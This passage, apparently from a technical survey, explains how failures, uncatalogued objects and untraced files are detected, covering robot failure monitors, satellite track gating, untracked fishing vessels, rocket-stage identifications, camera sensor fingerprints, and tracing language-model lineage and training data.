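| New | familiar | 43% | 73% |
| Both | both | 70% | 78% |

The monitor missed more than half of the steps that needed help in new situations, but did much better once its training included such situations. This supports the argument that failures are hard to predict in situations nobody has sampled, although uncertainty measures carry over to some extent. Karli and colleagues set conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score to miss at most 20% of the steps needing help. In new situations, the thresholds missed about 25% of these steps, and only about half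 of the thresholds' decisions were right.

Measured over whole runs, INSIGHT detected 96% of failures in familiar situations and 91% in new ones, but it also interrupted many successful runs. The published rates imply that about 45 of every 100 runs in familiar situations failed, and that INSIGHT raised an alarm in 43 of those and in roughly 24 of the 55 that succeeded.

Karli and colleagues also trained a simpler version of the monitor using only whether each run had succeeded, which takes much less work to label. In tests, the main version first asked for help around the sixth of about 15 steps in failed runs, and the simpler one around the eighth. The simpler version raised 0.12 alarms per successful run, compared with 0.71 for the main version. The better choice depends on whether a late warning is worse than an interruption. The tests did not measure whether a person could still have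 rescued the task when the monitor asked for help.

### What a safety case must show

Developers of dangerous machines often have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. Hodge and colleagues explain how a monitor fits into one. Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and derive requirements for each part. They make these measurable, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because nobody can test a requirement that only asks for "a robust detector".

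Suppose a delivery drone meets a dangerous situation once in 1,000 flights, and its operator accepts one accident in 100,000. The monitor and fallback together must prevent an accident in 99% of these situations. They could achieve this if the monitor detects 99.5% of dangers, 99.7% of those warnings arrive in time, and the fallback is safe in 99.8% of the cases with a timely warning. A published detection rate covers only the first of these three figures. Hodge and colleagues found that few papers on detectors report running times, and even fewer report worst-case times.

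Developers also need to show how independent the monitor's failures are of the policy's. If a policy fails on 1% of tasks and its monitor misses 5% of failures, the robot fails without warning on 0.05% of tasks. But if developers measured the 5% on a mixture of failures, the monitor may miss nearly all failures in a warehouse where most come from glare on a camera it shares with the policy. A separate monitor can make more independent predictions than one that reads the policy's own features, but it needs more computation.

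A safety case should also cover false alarms. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms, which are likely when real dangers are rare, slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it. For safety-critical uses, they consider a low rate of missed dangers more important than a high AUROC. A safety case gives no assurance about a robot outside its operational design domain, even though the robot may work well there.

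To show with 95% confidence that a drone handles at least 99% of dangers, testers must put it through about 299 independent dangerous situations without a single failure. These situations must also be representative of the dangers the drone will meet. Some of those dangers will be unforeseen, so Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to continue after deployment. When a monitor finds a new kind of situation, engineers should investigate it, add it to the training data where appropriate, and revise the operational design domain and the safety case.

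## Physical objects that no catalogue lists, from the 1960s

Novelty detectors compare an input with training data, but a satellite missing from a tracking radar's records may look just like thousands that are in them. The system has to work out from a moving dot whether the object is already in its records. In 1964, Sittler described how to decide which radar sightings belong to which target, and systems that track aircraft, ships and satellites still use similar steps.

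### Matching a sighting to a known object

The system first predicts where each listed object should be at the time of the sighting. It then measures the gap between prediction and sighting in units of the expected error. If z is the measured position, ẑ the predicted one, and S the covariance matrix of the gap, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor, then

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ).

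This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which also serves as a novelty score for neural networks. If the errors are normally distributed and S is correct, d² for a true match follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measured number. The system accepts the match if d² is below a threshold called the gate. For a radar that measures distance and bearing, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a gate of 9.21, which keeps 99% of true matches.

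Suppose the errors in the predicted position are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 km in each of two directions. The radar detects an object 3 km from the predicted position in one direction and 1 km in the other. Then d² = 3² + 1² = 10, which is outside the gate, so the system treats it as a different object. With two measurements, the chance that a true match has a d² above x is e^(−x/2), which is 1% at 9.21 and 0.67%, or about one true match in 150, at 10.

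A gate set to accept 99% of correct matches therefore produces some false unknowns by design. If a network records 100,000 sightings of listed objects a day, about 1,000 will go unmatched even when every uncertainty estimate is right.

Several images of the same object help. *Multi-frame Observation-to-Orbit Association for Angles-Only Measurements* (Harris, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) adds up d² over all the images in a short track. Three images with two angles each give six degrees of freedom and a 99% gate of 16.8. One simulation had two tracks and two satellites, with predicted positions uncertain by about 10 km for satellite 1 and about 2 km for satellite 2.

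| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d² for satellite 1 | 3.99 | 1.04 |
| d² for satellite 2 | outside the gate | 0.25 |

Track 1 fits only satellite 1, so track 2, which fits both satellites, must belong to satellite 2. A method that ignored the uncertainties and minimised the total distance might have swapped the two matches. The program can compare tracks with a catalogue of nearly 30,000 objects in less than 20 seconds.

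### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

An inaccurate S makes the gate unreliable. The table shows what happens in the two-dimensional example when the true standard deviation is 1 km but the system assumes a different value.

| Assumed standard deviation | True matches rejected | Area inside the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 32% | 7 km² |
| 1 km | 1% | 29 km² |
| 2 km | 0.000001% | 116 km² |

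A system that underestimates the error in its predicted positions wrongly labels nearly a third of its known satellites as unknown. If it overestimates the error, it almost never rejects a true match, but its gate, the region in which it accepts a sighting as a match, covers four times the proper area and so is about four times as likely to contain some other object. The system may then assign a new satellite's sighting to a known one and fail to report the new satellite.

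Realistic estimates of error are hard to obtain. *Covariance and Uncertainty Realism in Space Surveillance and Tracking* (Poore, Aristoff and Horwood, 2016), a working group's report for the US Air Force, lists eight general sources of error, including imperfect models of the forces on a satellite, biased sensors and earlier sightings assigned to the wrong object. It also warns that measurements taken within a few seconds or minutes of each other may be highly correlated. If ten readings all share the same error, their average is no more accurate than one reading, but a program that treats them as independent will underestimate the error by a factor of about three.

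Engineers who check only the accepted matches may miss the mistake, because the gate has already removed the largest errors. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) proves that gating always shrinks the spread of the remaining errors, and that choosing the nearest candidate shrinks it further. In the first row of the table, the average d² of all true matches is 8, whereas a correct S would give 2. The accepted ones average 3.7. An engineer who relied on that figure would conclude that the assumed standard deviation was too small by a factor of 1.4, when the real factor is 2.

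Matching by d² can also wrongly assign a well-tracked object's sighting to one whose position is very uncertain. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes this weakness for road traffic. Suppose a sighting is 2 km from satellite A, whose standard deviation is 1 km, and 10 km from satellite B, whose standard deviation is 10 km. Then d² is 4 for A and 1 for B, which favours B, even though the probability density at the sighting is about 22 times higher for A because B's possible positions are spread over a much larger area.

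Harris and colleagues weight competing matches by the chance that d² would be at least as large as observed. In this example, their formula gives B a weight of 82%, while the probability densities give A a 96% chance of being the correct match if A and B were equally likely beforehand. Their weights therefore seem unsafe when the uncertainties differ greatly.

### From uncorrelated track to catalogue entry

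If no listed object passes the gate, the system labels the sighting an uncorrelated track and estimates an initial orbit. Describing an orbit takes six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. Each telescope image gives two angles and no distance, so the system needs at least three images. But if the images are seconds apart, many orbits fit them almost equally well. Harris and colleagues note that initial orbits from such short, noisy tracks are unreliable.

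Operators therefore need more sightings before they can add a lasting catalogue entry. They can use the rough orbit to aim a telescope again, or search other uncorrelated tracks for one that fits the same orbit. *Orbit determination of space objects based on sparse optical data* (2010) tested automatic linking on a year of telescope data and linked 1,503 of 3,177 short tracks. Nobody knows how many of the rest it should have linked, and the test did not try to connect a first pair of tracks more than ten days apart. Singh, Horwood and colleagues tested another method in simulations in *Multiple Hypothesis Tracking (MHT) for Space Surveillance*. It keeps several possible groupings of the tracks open until later sightings favour one of them.

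An uncorrelated track often comes from an object already in the catalogue. A satellite that has fired its engines, for example, may be far from its predicted position. If the system then creates a new entry, the catalogue lists the same satellite twice and the old entry goes uncorrected. The old entry's predictions keep getting worse, so the next sighting is less likely to match it, and an analyst may have to sort out both entries.

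The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted 44,964 known objects in Earth orbit at the end of 2025. It classed 11,087 of them, about a quarter, as unidentified, meaning that their orbits were on record but nobody could trace them back to a launch. Only 45 of the 25,060 objects in low orbits were unidentified. Of the 8,488 objects added during 2025, 3,509 were unidentified. Part of this growth comes from better sensors, which pick up old debris that nobody can connect to a particular event.

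Many more objects are in no catalogue. ESA's model for August 2024 estimates 54,000 objects larger than 10 cm, 1.2 million between 1 and 10 cm, and 130 million between 1 mm and 1 cm. Even if every known object were larger than 1 cm, the catalogues would contain less than 4% of objects above that size.

Whole satellites can be unidentified too. When one rocket releases dozens of satellites for different owners, trackers may know all their orbits accurately without knowing which satellite is which. ESA follows such launches for 12 months and says that some satellites may never be identified. Until trackers know who controls a satellite, other operators can't effectively coordinate with its owner to avoid a collision.

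### Ships missing from public tracking

Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), creating a record that satellite images can be checked against. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared 53 billion AIS positions with satellite radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021.

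Metal ships reflect radar strongly, so the software looked for pixels much brighter than the surrounding sea. The threshold for a possible ship was 14 to 24 standard deviations above the local average, depending on the satellite and the date. A neural network then removed false detections and estimated each ship's length.

A radar image rarely coincides with a broadcast. A fishing boat that sends its position at 12:00 and travels at 10 knots could be anywhere within about 1.5 km by 12:05. The researchers used a year of AIS data to map where ships of each type and speed tend to be some minutes before or after a broadcast. They then scored every possible pair of ship and radar detection:

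score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here p is the probability density for that ship at the detected position, L_detect is the chance that the radar would detect the ship, and L_match reflects how well the ship's length agrees with the detection's. A 20-metre boat is therefore very unlikely to match a 200-metre detection, however close it is. The program accepts the best pair, removes that ship and detection, and repeats.

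The estimate of untracked ships depends on the lowest score the program accepts as a match. Too high a threshold counts broadcasting ships as untracked, while too low a threshold falsely matches untracked ships to broadcasts. The researchers calculated that about 17 million appearances of AIS-equipped ships should have been visible in the images, and chose the threshold that produced 17 million matches. This is a sensible way to get the total right, because false and missed matches should roughly cancel, but it gives much less assurance about any single ship.

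The study found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. The ranges come from varying the proportion of fishing vessels assumed when calibrating the classifier. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of fishing, but the radar images show that 70% of fishing vessels were in Asia. The densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was west of the Korean Peninsula. The previously unmapped activity there peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters.

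A vessel that is not publicly tracked may be operating legally. Countries differ on which vessels must carry AIS, satellites receive the signals poorly in some crowded waters, and some governments restrict data from receivers on land. Therefore, only part of the missing three quarters can be ships whose crews switched off their transmitters to hide.

The true untracked share is probably higher than the estimate, because the radar misses many boats shorter than 25 metres, small boats are less likely to use AIS, and at most about 2% of the detections are false. The study covered only 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, and 60–90% of fishing vessels farther out use AIS. The classifier that separated fishing vessels from others used length and surroundings such as depth and distance from port. It learned from ships that broadcast, so it may be less accurate where almost none do. An earlier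 study of remote waters, *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, found no sign of a large hidden fleet around French Polynesia or Kiribati.

### Tracing 2020 SO to a launch in 1966

An object's position can show that it is not in the records, but not where it came from. Because gravity is predictable, investigators who know an object's orbit well enough can often calculate its path backwards and look for a matching launch.

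Old images make the calculation much more accurate. Suppose an object moves in a straight line across the sky, and each measured position may be off by one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree). Two positions ten days apart leave an error of up to 0.2 arcseconds per day in its speed, so its predicted position could be off by 200 arcseconds after 1,000 days. If astronomers then find the object in an archived image from 500 days earlier, that error falls to about 4 arcseconds. Errors grow faster in real orbits, because each close pass by the Earth or Moon magnifies them.

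In September 2020 the Pan-STARRS1 telescope in Hawaii, which searches for asteroids, discovered an object that astronomers named 2020 SO. Its path around the Sun was very similar to the Earth's and hardly tilted, which is unusual for an asteroid but normal for something launched from Earth. Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated its path backwards in time and found that it had passed close to the Earth in September 1966. According to the University of Arizona's Lunar and Planetary Laboratory, he emailed colleagues to suggest that the object was the upper stage of the rocket that had launched Surveyor 2. That spacecraft crashed on the Moon on 23 September 1966, while its Centaur upper stage flew past and went into orbit around the Sun.

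The date was a good clue but not proof. In Pasadena Now's *JPL helps confirm near Earth object is rocket booster launched in 1966*, Chodas describes the close pass as "one of the possible paths". A chance match is also fairly likely when there are many launches to choose from. If 40 launches in a decade could have left such a stage behind, and the calculated date is accurate to within five days, a random date would match one of them about 12% of the time.

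Sunlight provided independent evidence, because its tiny pressure pushes a light, hollow object off course more than a solid one. JPL's *Earth may have captured a 1960s era rocket booster* reports that more than 170 position measurements over three months revealed this effect and confirmed that the object had a low density. A rough calculation shows why the effect was detectable. If sunlight were the only force acting, an empty steel cylinder 10 metres long and 3 metres wide, with a mass of 2.6 tonnes, would drift about 1,600 km in three months, compared with about 23 km for a solid rock of the same size and shape.

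Finally, astronomers tested what the object was made of. Its colours suggested that it was not an asteroid, so they measured its infrared spectrum, which shows how strongly a surface reflects each wavelength. They compared the spectrum with that of 301 stainless steel, the material of Centaur stages, but CosmoQuest's *New Data Confirm 2020 SO to Be the Upper Centaur Rocket Booster* (2020) reports that the match was imperfect at first. Fresh steel in a laboratory is a poor reference for steel that has spent 54 years in space, so they observed another Centaur stage, in orbit since 1971, and its spectrum matched the object's.

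The orbit, density and spectrum depend on different measurements, so one mistake is unlikely to explain all three. However, the spectrum could not have distinguished the Surveyor 2 stage from other old Centaurs, so identifying which Centaur it was still depends on the orbit. The stage passed about 50,000 km from the Earth on 1 December 2020. collectSPACE (2020) reported that it would return to an orbit around the Sun in March 2021.

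### Two wrong identifications

In March 2015 an asteroid survey found an object it labelled WE0913A. An astronomer in Brazil noticed that it was orbiting the Earth, which suggested that it was human-made. Bill Gray, who writes software for astronomers, and others calculated that it had passed the Moon two days after a SpaceX rocket launched the DSCOVR satellite that February. Its brightness was also about right, and they accepted the object as the rocket's upper stage. Gray later called this evidence "circumstantial", according to *The out-of-control rocket about to hit the moon*.

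The label stood for seven years. Gray then predicted that the object would hit the Moon on 4 March 2022, and news outlets reported that a SpaceX rocket was about to crash there. Space Explored's *US or China* (2022) reports that an email from Jon Giorgini of JPL exposed the error. The DSCOVR stage had gone into orbit around the Sun and was nowhere near the Moon.

Gray searched for earlier launches towards the Moon and found a better candidate, the Chinese rocket that launched the Chang'e 5-T1 mission in October 2014. A small satellite had travelled on the same rocket stage, and SciTechDaily reports that the satellite's recorded path closely matched that of WE0913A. The object's spectrum also suggested that it came from the Chinese rocket.

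The Chinese space agency said the stage had burned up in the atmosphere, but US Space Command confirmed that it had never re-entered, according to the University of Arizona's *Tracking an errant space rocket to a mysterious crater on the moon*. An investigator who trusted the Chinese statement would have ruled out the correct object.

The first identification was wrong because the search stopped at a plausible match. The rocket stage that launched DSCOVR would be expected to pass the Moon soon after launch, but other stages could do the same. Comparing several launches, or checking where DSCOVR had gone, could have revealed the mistake in 2015.

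WE0913A was matched to the wrong record. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center made the opposite error with 2018 CN41, a Tesla that it listed as an asteroid because its automatic check missed the car's existing record. The announcement contained clues to the mistake. The "C" in 2018 CN41 means that the images counted as the discovery were taken in the first half of February, and SpaceX launched the car on 6 February 2018. The Debrief's *Asteroid or Artifact?* gives the orbit's average size as 1.325 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and its eccentricity as 0.256. The orbit's nearest point to the Sun is therefore 1.325 × (1 − 0.256), or 0.99 times the Earth's distance, and its farthest is 1.66 times, near the outer edge of the orbit of Mars. Some asteroids have similar orbits, but so would a spacecraft sent from the Earth towards Mars.

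Checking more lists would not prevent every such error, because no complete list of objects in deep space exists. The US Space Force tracks objects in low orbits, but Flying's *Elon Musk's Tesla Spotlights Call for Transparency* reports that deeper space has no central tracking and too little public data on trajectories. If a rocket stage's owner has never published its path, the stage could pass every automatic check and enter the records as an asteroid.

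### How automated surveys sort unmatched detections

Astronomers could investigate 2020 SO by hand because such cases are rare, but a modern survey produces far too many detections to check each one that way. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began sending out public alerts in 2026, is designed to issue millions of them a night. Its software subtracts an older image of the same patch of sky from each new image and sends an alert for anything that has changed.

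The software then compares each change with its records, including the predicted positions of known asteroids. Outside teams run programs called brokers, which add information from other catalogues and sort the alerts into likely types, such as exploding stars. The remaining changes include unlisted asteroids, satellites and faults in the images.

A single unmatched dot is therefore weak evidence of a new object. To find asteroids, Rubin's software looks for two or more detections on the same night that could be one moving object. It then tries to link these groups across three different nights within about two weeks, and keeps the linked sets that fit a single orbit around the Sun.

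Requiring a third night removes most coincidences. Suppose each night leaves 10,000 false pairs of dots. If a pair from the first night could continue anywhere in one ten-thousandth of the searched area, that region will contain an average of one false pair on the second night, which gives 10,000 false links in total. Two nights determine an orbit much more precisely than one, so the predicted area for the third night is smaller. If it is only one ten-millionth of the whole, about ten false links remain.

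This rule suits asteroids, which stay in similar orbits for weeks. It can miss an object that crosses the survey's field on only one or two nights. It would also usually miss a rocket stage orbiting the Earth, as WE0913A was in 2015, because no orbit around the Sun fits the stage's movements well.

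## Tracing images, datasets and models with no recorded history, from 2006

Anyone can copy a digital file or delete its metadata, the stored notes on its date, device and software. But the camera, editing program or training run that created or changed a file often leaves statistical traces in its content, which investigators can use to reconstruct its history.

### Camera fingerprints

Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, identified cameras by the noise of their sensors. Because of tiny manufacturing flaws, one pixel may always read 1% too high and its neighbour half a per cent too low. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, a review of the field, gives the standard model:

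I = I₀(1 + K) + θ

Here, I is the recorded image, I₀ is the image without noise, K is the fixed error of each pixel, and θ is all other noise. K is the fingerprint because it stays the same across photographs, while most of θ changes.

To estimate K, an examiner smooths several photographs from the camera with a denoising filter and subtracts each smoothed version from its original. The remainder W is roughly KI plus noise. For L photographs, the estimate at each pixel is

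K̂ = (W₁I₁ + … + W_L I_L) / (I₁² + … + I_L²),

which is the K that minimises the sum of (W − KI)². Bright photographs count for more because K multiplies the light, and a completely dark one has no fingerprint. Suppose a pixel has a K of 0.01 and a brightness of 100, and the other noise has a standard deviation of 5. From one photograph, the estimate of K has a typical error of 0.05, five times K itself. From 50 photographs the error is 0.007. That is still poor for a single pixel, but the test combines millions.

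The examiner then correlates the W of a questioned photograph with K̂I. If the camera didn't take it, the correlation over a million pixels should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore ten standard deviations from zero. The usual score, peak-to-correlation energy, divides the squared correlation by the average squared correlation when the two patterns are shifted out of alignment. In this example the score is 0.01²/0.001², or 100.

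Examiners commonly treat a score above 60 as a match. The threshold comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), which used over a million Flickr images from 6,896 cameras. According to Kirchner, the test attributed 97.62% of images to the right camera at this threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4 in 100,000. Independent random noise would exceed the threshold less than once in a trillion comparisons, so nearly all the false alarms must have other causes, such as patterns that several cameras share. At that false-alarm rate, a search through 100,000 unrelated cameras would produce 2.4 false matches on average. A match with the camera of someone already under suspicion is therefore stronger evidence than the same score from a database search.

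### What phones do to the fingerprint

The test works only if each pixel in the photograph lines up with the sensor pixel that recorded it. Examiners can correct for cropping by trying different shifts, but phones often merge several exposures into one picture and align parts of them separately. Video stabilisation moves each frame by a different amount. Fingerprints usually survive ordinary compression, but Kirchner lists strong compression and low resolution, both common on social networks, as growing problems.

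Processing can weaken a camera fingerprint even when the images are aligned. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) compared fingerprints computed from the same images after different processing, and found that their correlation fell by 62% on average.

Phones also add their own patterns to photographs, which can make one person's photograph match another person's phone. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) traces one such pattern to the portrait mode on iPhones. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) finds another in several Galaxy models and reports that using raw images prevents the false matches.

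Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones. To limit false matches between phones of the same model and software version to 5%, they needed thresholds between 213 and 2,652 instead of 60. They then tried a corrected score, which subtracts the photograph's average score against the other phones of that kind. The table shows the share of true matches found with each score at a 5% false-match rate.

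| Phone and software | Usual score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, three versions | 30.0–51.7% | 44.0–70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 32.5% | 77.5% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |

The individual fingerprint therefore survives on these phones beneath the shared pattern. But the corrected score assumes that the true camera is among the candidates. Suppose phone A took a photograph, and the threshold is 59, as for iOS 26.1:

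| Phone | Usual score | Corrected, A included | Corrected, A missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 87 | – |
| B | 1,500 | −47 | −20 |
| C | 1,480 | −73 | −50 |
| D | 1,560 | 33 | 70 |

If the police never find phone A, the method wrongly identifies phone D. Loison and colleagues say the score is not yet suitable for real cases. A false-match rate of 5% is also far too high for a court, but they had too few phones to measure lower rates reliably.

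### Copied fingerprints and generated images

An attacker can also copy a camera's fingerprint to frame its owner. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, describe estimating the fingerprint from a set of the camera's images and adding it to a picture from another camera. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, simulated this attack 100 times. It raised the score from about 0 to 60 while changing the picture by the equivalent of about 0.3 brightness levels on a scale of 255, which nobody would notice.

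The copy can give itself away because it also contains some of the random noise of the stolen photographs. If c is the correlation between the remainders W of two images, the triangle test computes

T = the largest value of c(Y, i) × c(Y, j) × c(i, j)

for the questioned image Y and every pair i, j of photographs that the attacker may have used. In the simulation, the test detected every forgery at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

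This result is weaker than it looks because the innocent images in the simulation came from a different camera and would not have matched the victim's fingerprint anyway. A court would need to know whether the victim's camera really took the picture, and a genuine photograph from that camera also correlates with its other photographs. Geradts did not compare forged images with genuine ones from the victim's camera. The examiner also needs the photographs that the attacker used, and newer attacks with generative models weaken the link that the test relies on.

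A fully generated image has no camera fingerprint, but the generator may leave its own pattern. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how researchers adapted the camera method in 2019 by averaging the remainders of many images from one generator. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024) notes that generators of the same design leave slightly different patterns when trained under different conditions. These differences can help distinguish versions of a generator. *PRISM* (2025) describes a method for deciding which of several known sources produced an image, tested on 36,000 images from six generators. Like any classifier with fixed classes, such a method cannot correctly attribute an image from a generator outside its known set.

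Partly generated images are harder to trace. When an AI program fills in part of a photograph, it usually re-creates the whole picture and destroys the camera fingerprint everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that pasting the original pixels back around the edited area restores the fingerprint there exactly. The picture can then match a real camera even though part of it is invented. An examiner can look for the edit by testing small windows of the image for a missing fingerprint, but the results are less reliable because each window contains fewer pixels.

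### The order of edits

A camera match doesn't reveal what happened to a photograph afterwards. If several versions are available, investigators can infer the order in which they were made by estimating how well each could be turned into each of the others. For every ordered pair, a program finds the crop, colour change and compression that bring the first image closest to the second, and uses the remaining difference as the pair's dissimilarity score.

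Suppose a photograph exists in four versions: the full picture, a crop, the crop with a caption, and the full picture in black and white.

| From ↓ to → | Full | Crop | Captioned crop | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | – | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| **Crop** | 40 | – | 4 | 41 |
| **Captioned crop** | 44 | 12 | – | 45 |
| **Black and white** | 30 | 31 | 33 | – |

The score for deriving one image from another depends on the direction, because some edits destroy information. Cropping is easy, but nobody can recover the missing edges from the crop. The program searches for the tree with the lowest total score in which every version except the first has one parent. In that tree, the full picture is the parent of the crop and the black-and-white version, and the crop is the parent of the captioned one, for a total of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The best tree that starts from the black-and-white version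 totals 36. Choosing the lowest-scoring parent for each image separately would not work, because the full picture and the black-and-white version would each become the other's parent.

The method is unreliable for reversible edits. If one version is slightly brighter than another, brightening the darker one may cost about the same as darkening the brighter one, so the costs don't show which version came first.

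In real cases, the related images may be scattered among millions of others, and a composite has several parents, so its history is a graph rather than a tree. A program therefore first searches for images that share small distinctive details with the questioned one. It then searches again using the parts that the first results don't explain, such as a face from another photograph. Next, it checks that the matching details are arranged consistently, and finally it uses the strength and direction of the matches to connect the images.

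Researchers can score the resulting graph by its overlap with the true one:

score = 2 × (correct images + correct links) / (images and links in both graphs)

Suppose the true history has five images and four links, and a program proposes the same number of each but gets only four images and two links right. Its combined score is 2 × 6/18, or 67%, compared with 80% for the images alone and 50% for the links alone. A program can therefore get a high combined score even if it reconstructs the order poorly, especially if the scoring ignores the direction of the links.

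### Datasets that share rows

With tables of data, the clues are shared rows, columns and values. Suppose an investigator finds three files without documentation:

| File | Rows | Columns | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10,000 | 12 | – |
| Y | 8,000 | 12 | every row is in X |
| Z | 8,000 | 9 | same as Y without three columns |

Files that share rare values, such as long serial numbers or identical typing errors, are almost certainly related. Common values, such as "yes" or ages between 20 and 60, are much weaker evidence because unrelated tables often contain them.

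The overlap between the files does not show the order in which they were made. Somebody may have removed 2,000 rows from X to make Y, then dropped three columns to make Z. Or they may have started with Z, added three columns to make Y, then collected 2,000 more rows to make X. Y could also be the original of both. All these histories produce exactly the same files, so even a perfectly accurate measure of overlap cannot distinguish them.

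Irreversible changes can show which dataset was derived from the other, as they do for images. If somebody filled blank ages in Y with 41.3, and that is the average age in X but not in Y, they probably had X or an earlier file with the same rows. Rounding is another clue, since 3.14159 can be rounded to 3.14 but can't be recovered from it. Without such evidence, an accurate report lists all the histories that fit the data.

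### Which model came from which

Developers often make a new language model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data. Model-sharing platforms let them name the original model, called the parent, but this is optional and nobody checks it. It matters which model is the parent because the new model can inherit the parent's security flaws, and the parent's licence may restrict what the new model's developer can do.

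Related models are fairly easy to find when their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are available, because a child model starts with its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, found every parent–child pair in their test trees by measuring the distance between models' weights, though distance alone doesn't show which model is the parent. MoTHer, an earlier method that they review, identifies the parent from the share of extreme values among the weights.

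A statistical test can also estimate whether two models of the same design started from independent random weights. If they did, unit 7 in one should resemble unit 7 in the other no more than it resembles unit 20, because the numbering of a network's internal units is arbitrary. The tester measures how similar the units with matching numbers are, then shuffles one model's numbering 999 times and measures again each time. If the original order gives a higher similarity than every shuffle, the p-value is 1/1,000. The test detects shared weights even after considerable retraining, but it does not show which model came first, or whether two independently started models learned from the same data. Someone can also hide a model's ancestry from this test by renumbering its units, which does not change its answers. The tester then has to match the units up again before comparing them, and the simple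 p-value no longer holds.

Many commercial models can be examined only through their answers. Ogawa and colleagues describe two methods for tracing such models. Model Provenance Testing checks whether two models' next-word predictions are more alike than those of models known to be unrelated, and PhyloLM builds a family tree from similarities between answers. Neither method shows which model descends from the other, because the similarity between two models is the same in both directions.

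Their own method, TRACE, requires an intermediate level of access. The tester supplies a text, and the model returns the probability it gives to each word. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of its training examples, and later descendants partly keep this gain. For each possible parent f of a model m, the tester computes the average change δ in log-probability from f to m on each task. One version of the method, TRACE-Edge, then computes

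score = largest δ − the larger of (second-largest δ, size of the most negative δ).

A true parent should differ from its child on only one task, so its score should be high. Suppose somebody fine-tuned a base model on maths, then fine-tuned the result on translation. Another model was trained to write summaries. The table shows the possible parents of the translation model.

| Possible parent | δ maths | δ translation | δ summaries | Score |
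|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Base model | +0.7 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Summary model | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The maths model correctly comes first. The program then finds the tree with the highest total score, much as the image program finds the one with the lowest total. But the formula can fail if one task leaves a much stronger trace than another. If the translation model had gained 0.8 on maths and only 0.2 on translation since the base model, the base would score 0.6. The maths model, with the same 0.8 gain on maths, would score only 0.2, so the method would wrongly choose the base as the translation model's parent.

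TRACE-Set, the other version, lists the tasks on which each model has improved since the base model and looks for a parent with one task fewer. It would get this example right if its threshold for an improvement were 0.1. Ogawa and colleagues tested both on 25 trees of seven or nine models:

| Method | Access | Right parent, with training examples | Right parent, with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
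| Always name the base model | none | 32% | 32% |
| Similarity of answers | answers | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set | word probabilities | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | word probabilities | 74% | 56% |

The advantage nearly disappears when the tester doesn't have the training examples, which is probably the usual situation for an outsider. Without them, on trees that started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents, fewer than a tester would get right by always naming the base model. All these figures also assume that the tester knows the base model. If TRACE-Edge must also identify the base model, its accuracy falls to 71% with training examples and 48% without.

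The testers also knew every task and had every model in the tree, but in practice an intermediate model may be private or deleted. The method cannot represent a model made by merging two others, because that model has two parents. It can therefore help to check a claimed ancestry, but it is not accurate enough to establish one on its own.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, also relies on models assigning higher probability to their training examples. A tester compares how well the model predicts the suspected text with how well it predicts text it cannot have seen. If the model predicts the suspected text much better, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data.

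The comparison goes wrong if the two sets of text differ in some other way. Suppose a publisher suspects that a model trained on 500 of its articles from 2022. The model's training data ended in 2023, so the publisher uses 500 articles from 2025 for comparison. The model never trained on any of the 1,000 articles, but it learned about the people and events of 2022 from other sources, so its average surprise is lower on the older articles. If the average is 2.9 for the older articles and 3.1 for the newer ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, the difference is 6.3 standard errors, which is highly significant. The publisher would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on its articles, and testing more articles would make the false result more significant.

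One way to catch this is to train a simple program to tell the two groups apart without using the suspected model. If the program can separate them by names and dates, the comparison is unsound. Another way is to repeat the test on an older model that cannot have trained on either group.

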